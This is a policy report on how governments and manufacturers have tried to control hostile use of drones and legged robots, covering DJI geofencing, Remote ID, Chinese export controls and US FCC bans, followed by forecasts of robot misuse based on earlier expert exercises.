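In 2013 DJI introduced geofencing, software that keeps a drone out of mapped areas. Drones would not take off inside a restricted zone, and they slowed down and hovered when they reached the edge of one, according to Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. No law required geofencing. DJI chose the zones, and customers with permission to fly in one had to ask the company to unlock it. The system resembles copy protection on films and music, and Schneier (2015), in *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones*, predicted that it would fail in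 the same ways.

DJI added no-fly zones over Iraq and Syria between 24 and 27 February 2017, as Iraqi forces advanced into western Mosul. Kevin Finisterre spotted them in a software update, according to The National's *Drone manufacturer updates software to prevent devices being flown in ISIL territory*. He was later one of the two researchers who exposed the flaws in Unitree's robots.

Drone attacks seem to have stayed near their peak until at least June, though they should have dropped in March if the zones had worked well. In June, a Syrian fighter near Raqqa told French journalists that drones attacked his side 15 or 16 times a day, according to Rassler. Attacks fell steeply only later that summer, as the Americans carried out airstrikes and the group lost its cities.

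The zones may still have prevented some flights. Comparing DJI's drones with other makes, which the update did not affect, could show whether they did. A researcher at Bard College counted 32 types of drone in use in Iraq and Syria, enough for a comparison, but nobody seems to have published one. ITIC's *ISIS's use of drones in Syria and Iraq*, from an Israeli research centre, describes a captured DJI model released only in April 2017, so the group's buyers evidently did not think the zones had made the brand useless.

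DJI has since turned the zones into warnings. It did so in Britain, Belgium, Germany, France and some other countries from January 2024, in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June, and in the United States on 13 January 2025, according to DJI (2025). The app still alerts an American pilot near an airport or a nuclear plant but no longer stops the flight (Engadget, *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*). In November 2025 DJI announced that it would remove the hard restrictions worldwide, according to Paterson and Khalil's *The ungoverned sky* (2026).

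The staggered dates make this a better natural experiment than the one in Iraq. If the zones kept drones out, incursions should have risen in Germany early in 2024 and in Finland only after June. No one seems to have published a study of whether this happened. DJI said in January 2025 that Europe had seen "no evidence of increased risk", but it gave no figures and had an obvious interest in saying so. Drone incursions forced many European airports to ground flights later that year, but no one can attribute them to the change in DJI's software without knowing which makes of drone were involved.

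Many drones got through DJI's geofenced zones even before the company relaxed them. Paterson and Khalil count at least 57 drone incursions between 2015 and 2019 over American nuclear sites, which DJI's zones typically covered. Geofencing probably worked best on people who meant to obey the rules but strayed by accident. In 2017 a DJI spokesman told The National that the system was not meant to "thwart people who want to misuse our products".

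### Registration and Remote ID

Registration links a drone to its owner. Remote identification, or Remote ID, makes the drone broadcast its identity and position during flight. The United States requires Remote ID for most registered drones, Japan requires it for drones over 100 grams, and the European Union introduced it for many drones in 2024. Aviation authorities set these rules. Police or guards need a receiver within range to use the signal.

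Paterson and Khalil list the American rule among those that mandate geofencing. DJI says regulators chose Remote ID instead of geofencing. DJI's account fits the rule better, since a broadcast signal does not stop a drone from entering a restricted area.

In theory, the rule helps guards by making a silent drone look suspicious. How suspicious depends on how many harmless pilots comply. Suppose a fraction h of the drones near a power station are hostile and never broadcast, and a fraction c of the harmless ones broadcast as they should. Then

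P(hostile | no signal) = h / (h + (1 − h)(1 − c))

Remote ID becomes useful for spotting hostile drones only when almost all harmless pilots comply, and even then most drones that don't broadcast it may be harmless. In a hypothetical example, one drone in 1,000 is hostile and does not broadcast. If half of the harmless pilots comply, a drone that isn't broadcasting has a 0.2 percent chance of being hostile. If 99 percent comply, the chance is 9 percent.

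The signal does not help against an attacker who looks like a hobbyist. The man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 had scouted his targets with a drone beforehand, and he could have used a registered drone that broadcast its position. Users can also disable the signal or build a drone without one. About 350 drone intrusions at American military bases came to light in 2024, and Paterson and Khalil report that investigators could not identify the operators.

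Paterson and Khalil recommend wider use of Remote ID but offer no evidence that it has reduced attacks. A credible evaluation would be hard because drone attacks are very rare in the countries that enforce the rule. Armed groups in places where attacks are common, such as Mali and Myanmar, are unlikely to register their drones.

### China's export controls

China can restrict the supply of drones more than any other country, because most small drones and many of their parts come from there. An exporter of a controlled item needs a licence from the Ministry of Commerce, and customs officers check the licence at the border. Firms that break the rules face fines or prosecution, according to the translated notice in sUAS News' *China* (2023).

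| In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Licences for certain engines, payloads, radios and anti-drone equipment, and temporarily for some consumer drones |
| September 2024 | Licences for some infrared, laser and motion-sensing equipment, and a ban on exporting uncontrolled civilian drones for military or terrorist use |
| August 2026 | Case-by-case review of all controlled drone items going to the United States |
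| November 2026 | Licences for specialised autopilots and engines and for some long-endurance drones, with easier export of some common civilian products |

China has loosened the rules as well as tightening them. The licence requirement for consumer drones was to last up to two years (Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department, *Commercial Information Circular No. 539/2023*, 2023), but China ended it after one (Global Trade Alert, *China*). Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, says the latest change also eases exports of products now widespread in civilian use.

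Some of these rules have little to do with armed groups. The August measure applies only to exports to the United States, so it can't do much to keep drone-related items from insurgents in the Sahel, although Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026) gives national security and non-proliferation as the reasons for it.

The November rules address the problem more directly. Officials said they wanted to prevent "illicit" use of drones in conflicts, according to New Vision's *China tightens export controls on dual-use drones* (2026). However, one of the capabilities that triggers a licence requirement is flying continuously for three hours, and ordinary camera drones fly for less than one. For those drones, China has to rely on the general ban on military and terrorist use, which works only if the exporter knows or suspects what the buyer intends.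 The new rules have been in force for less than three weeks, so it is too early to judge their results.

Drone attacks rose steeply in Colombia and the Sahel after 2023. If the earlier controls had cut armed groups off, attacks should have slowed around the world. Fewer groups attacked with a drone for the first time in 2025 than in an average earlier year. This could be because the controls were working, or because most groups with a use for drones already had them.

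### Higher prices and new suppliers

The effects of China's controls are clearest in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Both are states with large budgets, so they could probably adapt more easily than an armed group.

| Place and time | Reported effect | How buyers responded |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, September 2023 | Some retailers sold out and others doubled their prices | Unclear |
| Ukraine, late 2024 | Prices of parts rose steeply | New supply routes through other countries |
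| Myanmar, 2023 to 2025 | Farm drones went from $3,000 to $6,250 | Buying parts, and looking beyond China |

The Russian figures come from sellers of farming, surveillance and industrial drones. The Moscow Times' *Russia Hit by China's Drone Export Curbs* (2023) relayed them from the newspaper Kommersant less than three weeks after the first controls took effect. Prices may have jumped partly because buyers rushed to stock up, and a doubling in September is weak evidence of the price a year later. In October, BBC News' *Ukraine fears drone shortages due to China restrictions* (2023) reported signs that fewer Chinese drones and parts were reaching either side.

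In late 2024, Chinese makers of motors, batteries and flight controllers cut or stopped shipments to Western drone companies, and prices of parts rose sharply, according to UNITED24 Media (2024). The Kyiv Post reported that Ukrainian companies had already set up other supply routes after an earlier round of restrictions. Some parts came through Poland and the Baltic states until China began to obstruct those routes too, according to UNN's *China restricts drone component supplies to Ukraine*. Ukrainian companies still made billions of dollars' worth of drones in 2025.

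A manufacturer's refusal to sell had even less effect. DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in 2022, but buyers got its drones from other sellers. In 2023, Ukraine bought 60 percent of DJI's worldwide production of Mavic camera drones, according to CSIS's *Why China's UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine's Negotiating Power*.

Nobody seems to have measured how long controls delayed armed groups' preparations. Doing so would be difficult because researchers rarely learn when a group first tried to buy a drone. Controls could matter more in the Sahel if Lyammouri and Milnes are right that a shortage of drones limits the groups there.

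### A border closure in Myanmar

Myanmar offers the best evidence on armed groups, because China began restricting their supplies at a known time, November 2024. According to DW, resistance groups carried out more than 130 drone strike events in January 2024 and fewer than 40 in February 2025, a drop of about 70 percent.

But strikes had been falling sharply since early 2024, well before China acted. The two monthly figures can't show whether the decline sped up after November.

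Higher prices are unlikely to explain the whole drop either. At the prices ACLED reports, a fixed budget bought 48 percent as many farm drones in 2025 as in 2023. If attacks had fallen in proportion, they would have gone from 130 a month to about 62, but they fell to fewer than 40. And only part of the price rise was due to China.

The army's jammers probably explain much of the rest. There were also fewer battles in which to use drones. One of the three ethnic armies behind Operation 1027 signed a ceasefire brokered by China in January 2025. Once the three had taken most of their home areas, they did not push much further into central Myanmar, as Arnold explains.

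A better test would compare groups that bought drones across the Chinese border with groups that bought them through Thailand. If the border controls mattered, drone attacks by the first set should have fallen more, after allowing for jamming. The test would understate the effect if many of the drones sold in Thailand had also come from China.

The controls probably made drones harder to get without stopping purchases, though accounts differ on how much difficulty they caused. The commander of a drone unit in eastern Myanmar told DW that they made it "really, really hard" to buy or build more drones. Zachary Abuza, who studies the region's insurgencies at the National War College in Washington, said groups were buying parts instead of finished drones and looking outside China. He thinks China may have slowed their purchases but "certainly didn't stop" them. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta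 Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) attributes 12 drone strikes to resistance forces and 40 to the army in a tally to late February 2026.

### The American ban on new foreign drones

On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment in the United States, put all foreign-made drones and their critical components on its Covered List. Equipment on the list can't receive new authorisation, and without authorisation nobody may import or sell it in the country. The components include motors, batteries, cameras and flight controllers, so the rule also affects American companies that assemble drones from imported parts. Two telecoms lawyers explain the rule in Autonomy Global's *10 Things You Were Afraid to Ask About the FCC's Foreign UAS* (2026).

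Companies can keep selling models that the FCC authorised before that date, but can make only trivial changes to them. The FCC can also ban those models later.

The list is meant to protect supply chains and prevent espionage, which is clear from the ways a company can get a drone removed from it. The company can pass a Pentagon review of cybersecurity and suppliers, show that 65 percent of the cost of the drone's components is American, or present a plan to move production to the United States. None of these involves checking who will buy the drone, and an American-made drone that meets all the conditions is just as useful to an attacker as a Chinese one.

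The ban could still have an unintended effect on misuse. Most manufacturers reach only 20 to 30 percent American content, so buyers will probably have fewer new models to choose from and pay more for them. That might deter an occasional lone attacker in the United States, though not while older models and second-hand drones are on sale. The ban has no direct effect on what armed groups elsewhere can buy. There is no credible evaluation of its effect on hostile use, and less than a year of sales under the new rules would be too little to judge by.

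The ban weakens the United States' bargaining power with DJI. Paterson and Khalil want governments to let manufacturers sell drones only if they build in safety features such as geofencing. The threat of losing sales works on a company that hopes to keep its customers, but DJI can't use any of the exemptions, so it can't sell new models in the United States whatever features it adds. The lawyers expected robots to be next, and a robot listing followed in 2026.

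### The UN's guidance and its critics

The UN's measures on drones and terrorism are voluntary, and nobody can penalise a government that doesn't adopt them. The UN's Counter-Terrorism Committee adopted the Delhi Declaration in 2022, and in 2023 member states called on one another to consider further measures against the terrorist use of new technologies, including armed commercial drones. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism followed with a list of good practices for keeping armed groups from obtaining, arming and using drones.

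DIIS concluded in 2024 that efforts to control commercial drones had made little difference. International rules rely on pressure between states, and an armed group has less to fear from sanctions or a travel ban than a government does. No arms-control treaty covers drones as a whole. National export rules vary in strictness, and some governments undermine them for political or commercial reasons. Drones are also sold on ordinary shopping sites such as Amazon.

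In 2026 Paterson and Khalil put more of the blame on differences between countries' rules. When one country requires a safety feature and another doesn't, manufacturers can design for the laxer market, and customers in the stricter one can order those drones online. They propose a common standard, with customs officers seizing drones that fail it.

That could work for rich countries that agree on a standard and inspect imports, but it would do little in eastern Congo or northern Mali, where governments don't control much of the territory. DIIS advises studying how particular groups get their drones and designing rules around that. This approach suits those places better, but investigators have usually learned how a group gets its drones only after the group has used them.

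Neither study tests whether any country that followed the UN's advice had fewer attacks. Attacks have risen since 2022, but many governments may not have acted on it, so the rise doesn't show whether the advice works.

### From one dominant maker to generic parts

In 2017 DJI had as much as 85 percent of the world drone market, according to some estimates cited in The National. It sold finished drones that depended on its software, so one update could reach most of the small drones in a war zone. A group that builds drones from generic parts does not need DJI.

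A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a company makes a fraction s of the drones that hostile users fly, its block works on a fraction w of those, and a fraction r of the blocked users find a substitute. The share of hostile drones that the block removes is

s × w × (1 − r)

A manufacturer's block on its drones removes a smaller share of hostile drones once groups learn to assemble their own, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a company makes 80 percent of the drones that hostile groups use, its block works on 70 percent of those, and half of the blocked users find a substitute, the block removes 28 percent of hostile drones. Once groups can assemble their own, the company's share might fall to 30 percent, and 90 percent of blocked users might find a substitute. The same block would then remove only 2 percent.

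Parts are harder to control than finished drones. Motors don't contain the software that keeps some finished drones out of restricted areas. Batteries and cameras have many other uses, so a seller can't easily tell what a customer is building. Many companies make these parts, so a buyer refused by one can go to another.

The Snake Island Institute describes Ukraine's large-scale move from emergency drone imports in 2022 to assembly at home by 2024 and 2025, which still depended on imported parts. Myanmar's resistance made a similar move with far less money.

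Many of those parts still come from China, so the Chinese government, rather than DJI, now has most of the remaining control. The British defence think tank RUSI (2025) found that China had directed drone supplies to Russia and away from Ukraine, and had withheld batteries from the American drone maker Skydio. China can evidently put pressure on buyers, as it also did in Myanmar, but there is no sign that it has done so with the groups in Colombia or the Sahel.

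## Controls on legged robots and how falling prices change their reach

Americans can still buy a Go2 but may not be able to buy its successor. On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-made mobile robots to its Covered List, so new models can't receive the authorisation they need to be sold in the United States.

The listing limits which robots reach the American market, but not who buys them. Manufacturers and governments have some influence over who gets legged robots and what the robots can do, mainly because a few Chinese companies make most of them. Falling prices will weaken checks on individual buyers but may do less to weaken control over the big manufacturers, and mass production could even strengthen that control.

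### How the US listing works

The FCC can't add robots to the list on its own. The White House convened a group of federal agencies, which determined that foreign-made robots pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The group sent this determination to the FCC on 27 July, and the law then required the FCC to list these robots.

The agencies' reasons were espionage, hijacking and dependence on foreign suppliers. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) quotes their warning that hostile actors could watch Americans through the robots' data or "remotely commandeer the robots". Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* reports that part of the evidence was a security flaw, found in 2026, that exposed camera feeds and maps of homes from thousands of household robots. The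 reasons the FCC quotes do not include violent groups buying robots.

The listing covers robots that move on the ground, can operate at a distance from a person and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) including any dock. They must also have a sensor, a network connection and software that controls them. A robot dog like the Go2 easily meets these conditions, as do warehouse robots and heavier household ones. Cars, drones, medical devices and robots bolted to a factory floor are exempt.

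A robot counts as foreign unless it is made in the United States and American parts account for more than 65 percent of the total cost of its parts. Parts from allied countries count as foreign. A robot assembled in Ohio from $1,000 worth of parts, including $700 worth of American ones, counts as domestic through 2028 but as foreign from 2029, when the threshold rises to 75 percent.

Lawyers' descriptions of the parts test differ. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* states that the test does not apply to commercial off-the-shelf products. If so, a company could assemble an ordinary robot dog in the United States entirely from Chinese parts and sell it as domestic. Sidley does not mention this exception, and Cleary Trade Watch, a law firm's blog, warns that a robot assembled in the United States from foreign parts could still count as foreign.

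A manufacturer can ask the Pentagon for a waiver until 1 January 2028. It has to disclose its owners and suppliers and present a plan to move production to the United States, including how many people it will hire and how much factory space it will add. Morrison Foerster thinks a company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers is very unlikely to get a waiver.

According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops can still sell models that the FCC authorised before the listing, owners can keep their robots, and the listing does not restrict what federal agencies buy. The listing also exempts parts sold separately, whereas the drone ban covers motors and batteries.

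Manufacturers of authorised robots need special permission to change the hardware. The FCC first granted it in October 2026, according to the legal bulletin *Covered List Roundup*. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that it went to Intel for its foreign-made factory robots. Companies may continue to release software updates that protect consumers until at least 2029. Without that exception, the rule, which is meant partly to prevent hijacking, would have stopped companies from fixing the flaws that make hijacking possible.

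Ma (2026), in *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*, reports that Unitree's main existing products are still authorised. The FCC could withdraw that authorisation later. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the FCC has already proposed ending imports of some "military-grade" drones it had previously approved.

### The GUARD Act

Congress was already working on a ban when the FCC acted. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Guarding the U.S. against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act of 2026* (2026), or GUARD Act, would give security agencies a year to decide whether humanoids and quadrupeds from companies in "countries of concern" pose an unacceptable risk. If the agencies missed the deadline, the FCC would have to list all of those robots.

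Lawmakers who supported the bill warned at a hearing in July that China was repeating the strategy it had used to dominate the drone market, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026). The head of an industry association for uncrewed vehicles also supported the bill (Robbins, *Testimony of Michael Robbins*, 2026). American robot makers would benefit from a ban on Chinese competitors, whether or not the security argument is right.

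On 22 July the House passed its annual defence bill, which includes part of the GUARD Act. That part would require the Pentagon to start determining whether to ban Chinese robots nationwide, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026). Cleary Trade Watch describes another provision in the same bill, also called the GUARD Act, that would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries.

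Neither provision was law in mid-October. By then the defence bill had passed the full House but only a committee in the Senate, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

The FCC's listing already does most of what the original GUARD Act proposed. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* points out, however, that the listing may not cover a robot that a foreign company designs but produces in the United States. The GUARD Act would cover that robot if the company were Chinese, along with robots from the company's joint ventures and from companies that license its technology, but it would not require anyone to check who buys a robot.

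### Pledges, state bills and rules in Europe and China

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots or help anyone else do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses where possible and to explore technical features that would reduce the risk.

The pledge has no outside monitor and no penalties, and Ghost Robotics, which has shown an armed robot dog, did not sign it. Unitree's quadrupeds appeared in China's military exercise with Cambodia 19 months after Unitree signed. This need not have broken the pledge, since the army could have bought the robots from a dealer, but it shows that a manufacturer's promise does little to control how its robots are used after they are sold.

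Some American states have tried to regulate use instead. A Massachusetts bill introduced in 2023 would have banned the manufacture, sale and use of robots with mounted weapons, with exceptions for the military and bomb squads. Boston Dynamics supported the bill, but it did not become law in that session. In 2025 North Dakota extended its harassment and stalking laws to cover the use of robots.

The European Union regulates robot dogs mainly as machines and connected products. Its Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, sets safety requirements and requires manufacturers to mark products with a type, batch or serial number. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to provide security updates for most connected products from December 2027. A serial number helps investigators trace a robot to the company that sold it, but neither law requires shops to record the buyer's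 name. EU export controls on robots cover specialised machines, such as those hardened against radiation, but not ordinary robot dogs.

China's Export Control Law addresses violent buyers more directly by requiring a licence even for an unlisted product if the exporter knows, or should know, that somebody may use it for terrorism. As with drones, this depends on the exporter having a reason to be suspicious. China also makes drone owners register under their real names, but it does not appear to have extended that requirement to robot dogs. Its work on robots has focused on technical standards, and the industry ministry set up a committee for humanoid standards in December 2025.

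### Who knows the buyer

Unitree's prospectus breaks its main revenue down by sales channel:

| Channel | 2022 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sales offline | 52.9% | 50.3% |
| Distributors | 33.7% | 36.2% |
| Direct sales online | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| JD.com, a Chinese online retailer | 0% | 3.6% |

Unitree therefore dealt directly with the customer for 60 percent of its revenue in 2025, down from 66 percent in 2022. For the other 40 percent, a distributor or JD.com knew who the buyer was, but Unitree may not have.

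Revenue shares understate how many cheap robots are sold through shops. JD.com mainly sells consumer robot dogs and accounted for about 41 million yuan of Unitree's revenue in those nine months. If all of that came from basic Go2s at list price, JD.com sold about 4,100 of them, or 23 percent of Unitree's quadrupeds. The number would be lower if some were more expensive versions, and higher if JD.com bought them at a wholesale discount.

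Even in a direct sale, Unitree learns only who is paying and where to send the robot. The brothers who bought equipment for the Islamic State had real companies and addresses. Unitree's five largest customers account for only 10.6 percent of its revenue, so it also can't learn much by watching a few big accounts.

Universities and other research customers have been the most reliable buyers of Unitree's quadrupeds, according to ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public*, and they are fairly easy to identify. But consumer revenue nearly quadrupled within a year. If that growth continues, more and more robots will go to people the seller knows almost nothing about.

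Manufacturing is much more concentrated. The newsletter *Unitree Going Public* puts Unitree's share of the world quadruped market at roughly 70 percent, similar to DJI's share of the drone market when it blocked flights over Iraq and Syria. A rule that applied only to Unitree would therefore cover most new robot dogs, wherever customers bought them. China has as many as 150 humanoid companies, but AgiBot and Unitree accounted for about 71 percent of shipments in 2025, according to Humanoid.guide's *China humanoid prices plunge as Unitree cites 72% drop*.

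### How each point of control changes as prices fall

The next table lists the places where a company or government could intervene. The ratings are judgements.

| Point of control | Leverage today | As robots get cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Large manufacturers | Strong | Depends on how many survive |
| Distributors and online shops | Moderate | Weaker |
| Software accounts and updates | Moderate | About the same, until independent software is good enough |
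| Hosted AI models | Weak | Weaker, as downloadable models improve |
| Motors and joints | Weak | Weaker |
| Advanced chips | Moderate, for the costlier versions | Uncertain |

Checking a buyer costs about the same whether the robot is cheap or expensive. If a check costs the seller $50, that is less than 0.1 percent of the price of a Spot, 3.6 percent of the price of a $1,400 Go2, and 7 percent if the Go2 falls to $700. A manufacturer could afford this, since checking all 23,037 buyers of Unitree's quadrupeds in 2025 would have cost about $1.2 million, or about 1 percent of Unitree's revenue from those robots. A small shop that earns $100 on each robot would be much less willing.

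Resale is a bigger problem because a check on new robots doesn't cover used ones. If companies sell 100,000 robots a year and each lasts five years, there will eventually be 500,000 in use. If one in ten of those changes hands each year, 50,000 used robots will be sold annually, and a third of all purchases will escape the check. There are few used robots now, so checks on new sales cover most buyers.

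Renting a robot has also become cheap. Humanoid.guide reports that the daily rent for a humanoid worth 100,000 yuan fell from 25,000 yuan in early 2025 to 2,199 yuan a year later. A lone attacker who needs a robot for one day could therefore rent one for about 2 percent of its price. However, a rental company wants its robot back, so it has more reason than a shop to check who the customer is.

Mass production could reduce the number of manufacturers. The company with the highest output usually has the lowest cost per unit, and many of the 150 humanoid companies survive on small orders from universities. If the price war bankrupts most of them, a regulator might need to deal with only three or four firms.

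That would help less if users learned to build robots from parts, as armed groups did with drones. Walking robots are harder to build, but many companies already sell their joints. Frost & Sullivan, a market research firm, estimates that the five largest makers of robot actuator modules, which combine a motor and gears, have only about 45 percent of the Chinese market. Unitree earned nearly 6 percent of its main revenue from components in the first nine months of 2025. Manufacturers would lose much of their leverage if someone began selling cheap kits of legs with walking software that worked straight away.

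Software gives a manufacturer some control after the sale. Unitree already limits the Go2's mobile-network link by region, and a company could also require an account or withhold updates. These controls work only on a robot that needs to connect. Someone steering a Go2 over its own short-range wireless link may not care about losing updates.

Hosted AI models give their providers less control still, because closing an account does not disable code that the model has already written.

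Specialised chips may be a better point of control for robots that process a lot of data on board. Kharon, a company that researches supply chains, found that Unitree's suppliers include apparent distributors of Nvidia's Jetson computers and Intel's RealSense cameras. The American government could restrict those products, but that would affect every university and factory that buys the robots, and it would encourage Unitree to switch to Chinese chips. The restrictions might not affect the basic Go2, since a robot that someone steers by hand needs much less computing power.

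China has most of this leverage. Chinese officials can give Unitree orders about sales in any country, while the FCC can only keep Unitree's products out of the United States. The FCC's strongest threat is to withdraw existing authorisations, which works only while Unitree still has American sales to lose.

### Checking buyers above a capability level

A government could require sellers to identify the buyers of more capable robots, such as those that carry at least 20 kg or climb ordinary stairs reliably. Children's toys and most school robots would be exempt. A university or an inspection company would have to prove its identity once, a fairly small burden.

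The threshold would be awkward to define. Boston Dynamics' own pages give different maximum loads for Spot, so Spot could fall on either side of a 20 kg limit. Other manufacturers might rate their robots at 19 kg to avoid the limit.

Checks would also stop many more harmless buyers than dangerous ones. Suppose one buyer in 10,000 plans violence, and the check catches half of these people and wrongly stops 1 percent of everyone else. Out of 20,000 buyers, it would stop one dangerous person and about 200 harmless ones, and someone would have to examine all of these cases.

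Armed groups could evade the checks by using front companies, as the Islamic State did. The checks would work better against lone attackers, who usually have nobody to buy for them, and against unusual orders, such as the repeated orders one Islamic State buyer placed.

This policy might work for perhaps five years, while capable robots are expensive and few companies make them. After that, large numbers of cheap robots would exceed the threshold. The government would then have to either check far more buyers or raise the threshold and stop checking buyers of robots it had once thought worth controlling.

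### Building limits into the robot

Manufacturers could program robots to stay out of certain areas, to carry less, or to stop working when someone reports them stolen. One software update could reach most robots of a given model, including used ones, so resale would weaken these limits less than it weakens checks on buyers.

The limits would inconvenience some of the customers who do the most useful work with the robots. Researchers buy Unitree's developer versions because they want to control the robot themselves, and a rescue team may need to use one in an area the manufacturer has blocked. Location limits that rely on satellite signals would also work badly in buildings and tunnels, where a robot dog is most likely to be useful.

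A remote off switch creates a security risk of its own. If Unitree can disable robots remotely from China, a hacker or the Chinese government might be able to do so too, and remote takeover is one of the dangers that led to the American listing. A switch that only the owner can use would avoid much of this danger, but it would help only against theft.

Skilled users could replace the robot's software, starting from the motion-control code Unitree has published, and share their method with everyone else. Built-in limits would probably last longest against people who buy one robot and don't modify it. The limits also depend on whether the manufacturer wants to keep them, and DJI eventually removed most of its own.

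### Regulating use

A law could ban armed robots, or the use of robots for stalking or smuggling, without restricting who can buy one. It would place almost no burden on lawful users. Falling prices would not make it obsolete, because the offence is the same whether the robot costs $70,000 or $700.

A law against owning a robot with a weapon mounted on it would not stop an insurgent group that is already fighting the government. It might deter ordinary criminals, but probably only a little, since smuggling and burglary are already illegal. Its main benefit would be to let police arrest an owner before an attack, provided they find out about the robot in time. Cheaper robots would make that harder only by increasing the number of owners.

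### The case against restriction

Tens of thousands of people and organisations already use these robots lawfully for research, teaching and inspection. Restrictions would certainly burden these users, but nobody has yet confirmed an attack of the kind the restrictions are meant to prevent, and such attacks may stay rare.

Cheap robots are especially valuable to researchers, even though the versions they can program cost more than a basic Go2. Chinese analysts quoted by Ma in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, warn that the American restrictions could slow robotics research in the United States. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the argument, but the warning is plausible. Laboratories can keep using the current models, so any slowdown should grow as those models go out of date.

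Restrictions can also weaken the leverage they depend on, as the American drone ban did with DJI. Buyers who dislike checks may switch to manufacturers that don't do them. A ban justified by national security can protect domestic companies from competition, so customers may pay more without anyone becoming safer.

The case for restricting legged robots early is that rules are easier to set while only a handful of firms make them. A government that waits for the first serious attack may face dozens of manufacturers and millions of robots already in circulation. This is a good reason to prepare, but not to license every robot dog now. The least burdensome preparation would be to have large manufacturers and their distributors keep serial numbers and sales records, and report bulk orders that seem unusual for the customer. This would have little effect on a person buying one Go2, and the records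 would help investigators begin tracing a robot found with someone who shouldn't have it.

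## Forecasts of misuse: expert judgement and an estimate from the drone record

There is roughly a one in five chance that a non-state actor will carry out a confirmed attack with a legged robot by the end of 2030. Regular attacks by any one group are much less likely. For dozens of groups to attack with robots by then, robots would have to spread faster than drones did.

These forecasts are judgements based mainly on the drone record, and nobody seems to have published a forecast of the same event. Experts have made related predictions since at least 2018. They were mostly right about drones and fake content, but none of the ground-robot attacks they imagined is known to have happened.

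### The 2018 forecast and its cleaning robot

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to foresee how people would misuse AI over the next five years. The project began with a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, which brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. The report had 26 authors, and not every workshop participant endorsed all of it.

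One of its scenarios is a fictional police report about a cleaning robot that kills a finance minister in Berlin. Investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam but can't identify the buyer, who paid in cash. In the story, shops in the Berlin area sell several hundred robots of that make every week. Sales of 300 a week would be 15,600 a year around one city, while Unitree sold 23,037 quadrupeds worldwide in 2025. A robot dog would be much easier to trace today because there are so few of them.

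Forecasters usually grade a prediction with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Brundage and colleagues gave no probabilities, so their predictions can be judged only roughly.

| Expectation in 2018 | What has happened since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial drones and other robots will be a growing threat | Groups attacking with drones rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023 | Right about drones |
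| Defences will lag behind attacks, because they are expensive | True in the Sahel, but Myanmar's army caught up with jammers | Partly right |
| AI will let one person attack with many machines | Human pilots still flew most of the small drones, as far as is known | Too early |
| Attackers will repurpose commercial ground robots | No publicly confirmed case with a legged robot | Not yet |
| The drone market may spread out, making manufacturers less useful as a point of control | Groups learned to build drones from generic parts | Right, for a different reason |

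The first prediction was fairly safe, since the Islamic State and Hamas were already attacking with drones. The absence of a robot attack counts only slightly against the forecast. The five-year period ended in February 2023, five months before the Go2 went on sale, and Brundage and colleagues had warned that much of robotics was progressing more slowly than the rest of AI.

### University College London's ranking of AI crimes

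In February 2019, University College London held a two-day workshop to rank the crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. The 31 participants were 14 academics, 10 people from the police, defence and other public bodies, and seven from companies. Most worked in Britain.

Groups of four to six people compared the crimes on four measures: harm to victims, profit to the criminal, how achievable the crime was, and how hard it would be to stop. For each measure they sorted the crimes into columns, with room for only a few at either end. This forced them to pick out extreme cases and kept them from rating everything as serious. The organisers averaged the results for 18 categories of crime and calculated

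severity = min(achievability + difficulty of stopping it, harm + profit)

A crime's severity is the lower of the two sums, so a crime must be both feasible and damaging to rank high. A crime that scores 2 for feasibility and −1 for damage has a severity of −1.

Fake audio and video ranked highest. The other five crimes in the highest group were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Autonomous attack drones and stolen military robots ranked in the middle. "Burglar bots", small robots that help a burglar get into a house, ranked low because each could do little damage and simple physical barriers would stop them.

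Later evidence supports the emphasis on fake content. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) describes extremists using AI to make deepfakes and propaganda and to help with recruitment. Driverless vehicles have not become a known terrorist weapon, but the 15-year period runs until 2034.

The workshop was weaker on drones. The organisers wrote afterwards that criminals did not typically use them for violence, although non-state groups had carried out 252 recorded drone attacks in 2017 alone. This may be because the participants were thinking mainly about crime in Britain; people in Mosul would probably have ranked drones higher.

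A newer exercise focused on social robots, which are designed to talk to people and keep them company. *Anticipating Crime and Security Risks Enabled by Social Robots* reports that 21 experts spent two days identifying 21 threats and 17 countermeasures. The exercise appears to be the workshop that the same university held in December 2024, which techUK's *Social robotics and crime sandpit event* advertised to people in industry, government, policing and charities.

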